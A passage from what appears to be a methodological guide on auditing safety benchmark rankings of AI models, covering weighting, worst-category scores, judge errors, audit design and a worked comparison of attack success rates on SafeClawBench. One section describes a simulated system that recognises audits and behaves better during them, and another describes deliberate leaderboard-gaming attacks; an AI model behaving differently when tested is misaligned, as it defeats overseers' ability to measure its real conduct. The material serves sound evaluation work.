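Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests on their leaderboard. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the model that leads under equal weights lost first place in 38% of draws, and 23 models came first at least once. It lost first place in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal and in 63% when they were usually very uneven. That model ranks 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

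Those figures probably overstate the problem for most safety comparisons. With thousands of models, many have nearly the same average as the leader, so a small change is enough to put one of them ahead. A change at the top can leave the rest of the ranking mostly intact. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth, but nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

Changing the weights barely affected the ranking in *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), which compared 11 methods for preventing image generators from producing harmful pictures. *SPQR* scored each method on safety, adherence to the prompt, image quality and robustness (staying safe after further training on harmless images). It combined these scores with a harmonic mean, which penalizes a low result on any one measure more than an ordinary average does. Doubling the weight of safety or of robustness left the order unchanged.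 Tripling the weight of robustness gave a rank correlation of 0.991 with the original order, and the top three methods stayed the same.

The measures disagree even though the ranking is stable. RECE ranks first overall but sixth for safety alone. About 6% of its images were harmful before the further training, compared with 0.2% for the safest method. RECE comes first overall because it scores at least 0.93 on all four measures, while the five safer methods score no more than 0.73 on robustness. Calculated from the published scores, the weight on safety would have to be about ten times the weight on each of the other measures before any of those five overtook RECE. But someone who will use the generator without training it further doesn't need the robustness score and could reasonably prefer a different method.

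*SPQR* reweights properties of a system rather than categories of prompt. The same is true of the privacy index by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, which tests whether AI agents send private information to tools that do not need it. For example, an agent arranging a medical visit might copy the patient's symptoms into a payment note. The index gives equal weight to five measures of such leaks:

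- the overall leakage rate
- the rate weighted by how sensitive the information is
- the average rate per tool
- leakage through free-text fields
- leakage in the intermediate steps of a task

The main results list the first four measures for nine agents. On the 1,150 invented business tasks, all four measures rank 35 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order. The exception is GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are close on all four, so reweighting the measures could change only the order of those two. The measures agree partly because they count many of the same leaks.

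The agents with the best and worst index seem to swap places on the fifth measure, leakage in intermediate steps. The figures for this measure are missing, but they can be found by subtraction if the index is the plain average that Hu and colleagues describe. They imply that Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has the best index, leaks most (19%) and GLM 5.1, which has the worst, leaks least (9%). Doubling the weight of this measure would leave the top five agents in place but move GLM 5.1 from ninth to sixth. GLM 5.1 would catch Gemini only if a third of all the weight moved to this measure.

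These implied figures are uncertain because the published results do not fully match the paper's formulas. Under those formulas, the free-text rate can never exceed the overall leakage rate, yet it does for every agent. On the 1,000 tasks adapted from other benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 has a better index than GPT-5.5 (15.8 against 16.8, where lower is better) despite leaking more on all four listed measures. Under the stated formula, the missing measure must account for this result, so it is not a strict reversal. Moving about 7% of the weight away from that measure would put GPT-5.5 ahead.

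### When two categories pull in opposite directions

An average is least informative when models that do well in one category tend to do badly in another. Sha and Zhao give a simple limit. Put two scores on the same scale, with equal variance, and let ρ be their correlation across models. An equally weighted average of the two then has a correlation with each of

√((1 + ρ)/2).

Any other positive weights would bring the average closer to one score and further from the other, so this is the best result for the worse-represented score. With ρ = 0.96, the limit is 0.99, and the average represents both scores well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found correlations of about −0.7 between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The limit is then about 0.39, so a single average would be a poor guide to either ability.

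The correlation between two categories depends on which models are in the sample. On the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao studied, scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 across a group of 188 better-known ones. They call this Simpson's paradox and attribute it largely to model size. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because after adjusting for it the correlation is still +0.32 in the full set and −0.63 in the smaller group. An evaluator should therefore check for conflicts between categories among models similar to those being compared.

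### Use a worst-category score only with enough prompts

Every weighted average lets a good result in one category make up for a bad one in another. But an attacker who can choose what to ask for may go straight to the model's weakest category. If a model helps with weapons, its good record on fraud doesn't make that help less dangerous. This is the main argument for ranking models by their worst category.

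The main problem is that a tiny category can determine the ranking. In an example from outside safety, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*) had four models sort 253 answers from Japanese companies to investors' questions into five classes, from strong refusal to strong commitment. Only two answers were strong refusals, so a model's accuracy in that class had to be 0%, 50% or 100%.

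When models were ranked by worst-class accuracy alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first under all three methods that Chang and colleagues used to combine rankings from different test settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second, third or fourth, depending on the method. By exact accuracy on all 253 answers under the standard settings, Claude came first with 61.7% and Gemini third with 55.3%. Claude's lead is also uncertain because no difference between two models was significant after correction for the six comparisons. But that lead is based on all 253 answers, whereas just two answers can decide the worst-class ranking.

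Chang and colleagues avoided choosing between the scores by their results. Before ranking the models, they set three conditions for using a score:

- Always guessing the commonest class must leave at least 15% of the scale for models to improve on.
- The class that determines the score must contain at least 50 items.
- The gap between the best and worst models must be at least as large as the score's standard error.

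Worst-class accuracy failed the second and third conditions. A score that credited near misses failed the first, because always guessing "weak commitment" would earn 91%. The three methods of combining rankings agreed once those two scores were left out.

A safety evaluator could adopt similar conditions, but should not drop a small category just because it fails them. If the category covers a serious harm, the evaluator should write more prompts for it. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report the results as counts, such as two failures in five attempts, and leave them out of the ranking.

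Noise also makes worst-category scores too low. Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of harmful prompts in each of ten categories. Its worst observed rate will average about 79% with 20 prompts per category and about 87% with 200. To compare two models' worst results fairly, both models therefore need to be tested on the same number of prompts in each category.

Requiring a minimum score in every category has a similar problem. If a model truly refuses 97% of prompts in each of ten categories and the minimum is 95%, it has about a 43% chance of passing all ten when each is tested with 100 prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each, it would almost certainly pass. A minimum is still useful when a good score in one category cannot make up for a failure in another, and the evaluator can then rank the passing models by their average score.

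An overall grade can hide the same choice. Before relying on one, such as a grade from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, a reader should find out whether it is based on all responses pooled together, the average across hazards or the worst hazard. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, and a model gives harmful answers to 12% of the prompts for one hazard and to none of the other prompts. Its pooled failure rate is 1%, which might earn a good grade, but a grade based on the worst hazard would use the 12% rate.

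### Leave some models unranked

An evaluator can also leave two models unranked relative to each other when categories disagree. Under this partial order, model A ranks above model B only if A does at least as well in every category and better in at least one. On *SafeClawBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 would rank above the other four models, but GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 would be unranked relative to each other. Any rankings that remain hold for every choice of weights, although the evaluator still needs to test whether they could be due to noise.

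If a model must lead in every category to rank above another, a long list of categories leaves few models ranked. If two models are equally likely to lead in each category, independently of the others, the chance that one or the other leads in all six categories is about 3%. Adding even one measure can greatly reduce the number of ranked pairs. The four listed measures in *ToolPrivacyBench* rank 35 of the 36 pairs of agents on the invented tasks. If the implied figures for the fifth are right, adding it leaves only one pair ranked, with MiniMax M2.7 ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash.

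A useful compromise is to rank A above B only if A leads under every set of weights that people seriously propose. In the four-category example, A would rank above B because it leads whenever each category has between 15% and 40% of the weight. If A had to lead under every possible set of weights, the two would be unranked, because A trails in one category.

The evaluator should fix both the categories and the range of weights before seeing the results. In the same example, the evaluator could publish this result: "A leads B by 3 points at equal weights and stays ahead as long as each category has 15% to 40% of the weight. B leads by 6 points in the fourth category." Someone who cares most about the fourth category can then see that B may be the better choice.

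## Carry out the audit and state a verdict

An outside auditor usually starts with someone else's ranking and must check whether the evidence supports it. The checks work best in a fixed order, because an early failure can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the two models answered different questions, a significance test cannot make their scores comparable.

| Step | What the auditor needs | What stops the audit | What the auditor records |
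|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim | Model versions, score, categories, weights and the smallest gap that matters | Nobody can explain why a better score means a safer model | A dated copy, made before seeing the results |
| 2. Obtain item-level results | Every prompt, response and label, with the settings and the judge's instructions | The developer supplies only one total per model | Anything the developer withheld |
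| 3. Reconcile every count | The planned number of prompts in each category | Missing results could reverse the order | Prompts planned, scored, excluded and missing for each model |
| 4. Recompute the score | The scoring rule, including which direction is better | The new figure differs from the published one and nobody can explain why | Both figures |
| 5. Compare the prompts | The list of prompts each model received | One model has no prompts in a category that the claim covers | Standardized scores and Kitagawa's two parts |
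| 6. Check the subgroups | The rule that assigns prompts to categories, and its date | The rule depends on the compared models' responses | The rule and any categories added later |
| 7. Test for noise | Paired results, with repeated responses grouped by prompt | The confidence interval for the aggregate gap includes zero | The interval and the results of the McNemar and Gail-Simon tests |
| 8. Test the judge and the setup | Human labels for each model and category, and a second reasonable setup | The order reverses or becomes uncertain after correction for the judge's errors | The judge's error rates for each model, and the order in each setup |
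| 9. Vary the weights | The weights that people seriously propose | Nothing, because a change of order is a finding | The flip distance and the weights at which the order changes |

The claim should also specify whether both models get the same prompts or the tester may adapt them to each model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same graders and scoring criteria for every model. It allows the prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. In a safety test, adapted prompts suit a claim about determined attackers, as long as the tester puts equal effort into attacking each model. The tester should develop the attacks on one set of prompts and report results on another.

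Steps 3 and 4 can reveal problems even in well-organised public data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* page gives item-level results for six older models on prompts that they should refuse. The page describes 939 prompts but has results for only 938. It gives GPT-4's harmful response rate as 2.4%, which matches 23 responses out of 939. No whole number of responses out of 938 gives 2.4% with ordinary rounding, so the rates may come from the full set. One prompt could not change this ranking, but the same arithmetic can reveal more serious gaps.

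The page also ranks the models from most to least harmful, because it sorts them by a score it calls accuracy, in which 1 means a harmful response. ChatGLM2, which responded harmfully to 9.1% of the prompts, comes first, and Llama 2 7B, with 0.3%, comes last.

### When the developer will not release everything

Some prompts and successful attacks are too dangerous to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends sharing them only with trusted parties, such as government evaluators, and telling the public how the evaluator built and validated the test. It also says evaluators should disclose any relationship with the developer.

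An auditor who cannot see individual results can still learn a lot from complete tables of counts. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of whether two conventional prediction models treated racial groups differently. One model predicted reoffending after release on parole, and the other predicted public health coverage. Depending on the simulation, the auditor received tables of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without them.

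The tables usually gave accurate answers, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy. Small samples of individual records were less reliable. When the true gap between the groups was 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 pointed to the wrong group. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that ordinary sampling error would make only about 1% and 5% of these samples wrong, so the simulation's repeated resampling may have inflated the observed error rates.

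Zaccour and colleagues recount that in 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud detection algorithm for childcare allowances using only tables of this kind. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

For two language models, A and B, the most useful table gives four counts in each category: the number of prompts that both models refused, only A refused, only B refused, and neither refused. A developer can release these counts without revealing any prompts. They are enough to compute McNemar's test, the Gail-Simon test and the flip distance. But the auditor cannot use them to check that the labels are correct or that the prompts are harmful, so the verdict should say that the auditor assumed both.

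### Test the audit itself

An auditor's software can contain errors that produce plausible numbers, so before the real comparison, the auditor should run three tests on cases with known answers.

The first is to score one model twice under two names. If the auditor copies a file of labelled responses and changes only the model's name, every result must be identical. If the model answers the prompts again, small differences are normal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness, because of how the provider processes requests.

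When a model is compared with itself on fresh responses, about 5% of tests should be significant at the 5% level. In 20 independent comparisons, four or more significant results would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A common cause of too many significant results is treating repeated responses to the same prompt as if they came from separate prompts.

To detect a judge that favours a model's name, the auditor shows the judge the same responses with the two models' names swapped and checks whether any labels change. This test cannot detect a judge that misreads one model's style, because swapping the names does not change the style of the responses.

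The second test is to run the software on artificial data with a known reversal, such as the first constructed example, with its overt and disguised requests. The software should reproduce the totals and Kitagawa's two parts, and warn that the prompt mixes differ. It should not give this warning on a second dataset in which both models answer the same prompts.

Planted data can also show what an audit is likely to miss. For instance, with 50 prompts per category, the Gail-Simon test rarely finds a crossing of 5 points each way. An auditor who ran that simulation first would know that finding no crossing with so few prompts is very weak evidence that none exists.

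The third test is to include prompts whose right label is beyond dispute. These should include ordinary questions that any model ought to answer and requests that any well-aligned model ought to refuse, like the control prompts in *RefusalBench*. If a model refuses the second kind less often than milder requests, as GPT-5.4 Mini did, the auditor should read the responses before trusting either refusal rate.

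The judge needs its own easy test cases, such as a flat refusal or a complete and harmless answer written by the auditor. If it labels 30 out of 30 correctly, its error rate on responses of that kind is probably below 10%. Any mistake on these cases is a reason to stop and find the cause. Borderline responses still need human labels, because a perfect result on easy cases does not show that the judge can label harder ones correctly.

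### Small categories and favourable prompt mixes

A model can pass an overall audit while failing often in a small category. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated an audit that passes a system if its failure rate is convincingly below 5%. With 400 cases, a system can fail at most 11 and still pass. In one simulation, the system failed 15% of cases from a subgroup that made up 1% of its use, and 2% of all other cases. It passed the 400-case audit with probability 0.849. With 1,600 cases it was almost certain to pass, because a larger audit measures the low overall rate more precisely.

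An audit of 400 cases would include about four from that subgroup. Even if the system handled all four correctly, its failure rate there could be as high as 60% by the same statistical standard. Showing that the subgroup's rate is below 5% would take at least 72 cases without a failure.

deVadoss calculates that 312 cases from the subgroup would give a system with an acceptable failure rate there an 80% chance of passing. If the auditor has to sample real use at random, collecting that many takes about 31,200 cases in total. Someone who can write prompts for the subgroup needs only the 312, which is a good reason to test rare but serious harms separately.

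The audit's result also depends on the declared mix of cases. In another simulation, *Conformance as a Distribution* covers 500 systems, each with eight types of use and failure rates between 1% and 12%. The company deploying each system told the auditor how common each type was. When companies overstated how common the types with low failure rates were, the average chance of passing rose from 2.3% to 48%. Most of these systems should have failed the audit, since the true failure rate was above 5% in 421 of the 500.

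The algebra used for the flip distance also limits how much a misstated mix can hide. With category rates from 1% to 12%, misstating 20% of the mix can understate the overall rate by at most 2.2 percentage points. An auditor with access to usage records can compare them with the declared mix. In the simulations, a large enough penalty for the difference brought the rate of wrongful passes back to about 0.2%.

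A system that recognises an audit and behaves better during it is harder to deal with. deVadoss simulated one with a true failure rate of 6% that failed 60% less often whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised every test case, it passed the audit 74% of the time. If the auditor instead secretly chose cases from real use and judged them afterwards, it passed only 0.2% of the time. Auditing this way requires access to real conversations and a judge independent of the company. All of these figures come from simulations without language models, so they show how such failures work but not how common they are.

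### Keep some prompts back

Publishing results by category and letting readers choose the weights makes a ranking more useful, but it also gives developers more information about the test. A developer can keep the changes that raise a published score, even if some help only on the test's prompts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies how much this can matter when a leaderboard reuses the same hidden questions for a long time.

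With one fixed score, the number of questions needed to keep the best published score accurate grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If users can weight enough categories freely, that number grows in the worst case with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 1,000 to 1 million submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32.

The researchers also attacked four benchmarks of general ability. They submitted thousands of routers, which are programs that use a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to choose which routers to combine into a final one. They called this final router a false winner if it ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones.

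When the leaderboard showed only new record scores, the final router was a false winner in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also showed category results for any router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten in every category. The final router never ranked first on the new questions.

These were deliberate attacks that made 2,048 to 32,768 submissions and used no safety tests. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Even so, an auditor should be wary of a narrow lead on prompts that developers have had many chances to optimise for.

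An auditor can guard against models that have trained on the public prompts by keeping other prompts private and using those for the final comparison. ISED recommends comparing results on private and public prompts to check for such training. If A leads B on the public prompts but clearly trails on similar private ones, the private result better predicts how the two will compare on new requests. If the private set is too small to show which model leads, the auditor should write more prompts rather than rely on the public result.

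In 2026, NIST began offering tests of this kind through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which it describes as voluntary testing on withheld data, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, developers can submit models and learn how they compare with competitors, and researchers can contribute datasets and have NIST test leading models on them.

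The programme could prevent several of the problems that make rankings unreliable, but it does not yet test refusals. Its first tasks are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST has warned that results on the few early tasks may not predict performance elsewhere.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

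*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises the draft, in which NIST asks evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, report standard errors or confidence intervals, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. These requests directly support steps 1 and 7 of the audit.

The international network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and adds advice on records, such as keeping full logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and code version. It recommends a small trial run first and a comparison with published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean that the provider is running a degraded version of the model. The guide mainly covers tests of ability and leaves out refusal testing and the interpretation of results,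 so a safety auditor must find rules for both elsewhere.

European rules focus on whether each evaluation or system meets a standard. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. deVadoss notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be assessed before they go on the market, but does not specify how confident the assessor must be in the result. Two systems could both pass such an assessment without anyone learning which is safer.

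### Choose one of four verdicts

At the end, the auditor should give one of these verdicts:

1. The order holds in every subgroup. The leading model passes a one-sided significance test in each listed category, so it ranks first under any weights that are the same for both models.
2. The order holds only for stated weights. One model clearly leads at the weights in the claim, but the evidence does not show that it leads in every category. The auditor states the range of weights over which the lead remains clear.
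3. The data cannot settle the order. The comparison is fair, but noise, missing results or uncertainty about the judge's errors leaves either model able to rank first.
4. The comparison is invalid. The score does not measure safety, the prompts are not comparable, or the labels favour one model in a way that the auditor cannot correct.

The auditor should first check whether the comparison is valid, then whether the data settle the ranking, and then consider the subgroups. More data of the same kind can resolve an unsettled comparison but not an invalid one, which needs a different test or different labels. Neither verdict means that the models are equally safe. Showing that would require an equivalence test.

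Every verdict applies to a particular test setup and list of categories. If the models' order changes under a second setup that suits the intended use equally well, the auditor should limit the claim to the first setup or say that the order is unsettled.

### An audit of GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1

*SafeClawBench* (2026) suits a worked example because it reports each model's attack success rate, where lower is better, on six types of attack with 100 cases of each. The claim to audit is that GPT-5.5 resists these attacks better than GLM-5.1 when the six types have equal weight and the agents have no added protective instructions. This audit uses only the published rates by attack type, so it cannot check individual responses.

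Each percentage point represents one case. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 28, 10, 1, 45, 44 and 15 cases, a total of 143 in 600, or 23.8%. Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded in 21, 15, 5, 57, 57 and 10 cases, a total of 165, or 27.5%. Both totals match the published overall rates.

Both models faced the same 600 cases, so their prompt mixes are identical and a strict reversal is impossible. The attack types do not depend on the models' responses. Some types overlap, but each case has only one label, so the audit can continue.

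GPT-5.5's rate is 3.7 points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 8.1 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the audit stops at the test for noise. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent samples within each attack type because the rates do not show which cases both models failed.

Paired results could settle the question. The 22-case gap would be significant at the 5% level under McNemar's test if the models had different outcomes on fewer than 126 of the 600 cases. They would differ on about 189 if their failures were unrelated within each attack type. They probably fail on many of the same cases, but checking whether the overlap is large enough requires the item-level results.

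The auditor would also need human labels for both models. If the judge had wrongly counted 22 more attacks as successful against GLM-5.1 than against GPT-5.5, the true totals would be equal. Extraction attacks deserve particular attention because GPT-5.5 leads by 13 cases on them, but across all five models the benchmark's follow-up audit found evidence of harm in fewer than half of the successful ones. Without extraction attacks, GPT-5.5's lead would be only 9 cases in 500.

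The third verdict therefore applies, and the auditor could write, "Attacks succeeded 3.7 points less often against GPT-5.5 than against GLM-5.1, but the data are not enough to show which model resists them better." If paired results and human labels confirmed GPT-5.5's lead, the second verdict would apply instead. GLM-5.1 did better on two attack types, and moving 18.4% of the weight would be enough to make the scores equal.

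The same table gives a firmer result for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 54 of 600 cases, a rate 14.8 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's (95% interval 11.1 to 18.5). But Opus's lead is significant on only four of the six attack types.

If human labels confirm that the judge treated both models fairly, the second verdict applies here too, but over a much wider range of weights. For example, if the other five types share the remaining weight equally, Opus's lead stays statistically significant until extraction gets about 60% of the total. Someone concerned almost entirely with extraction would need more extraction cases before choosing between the two models.
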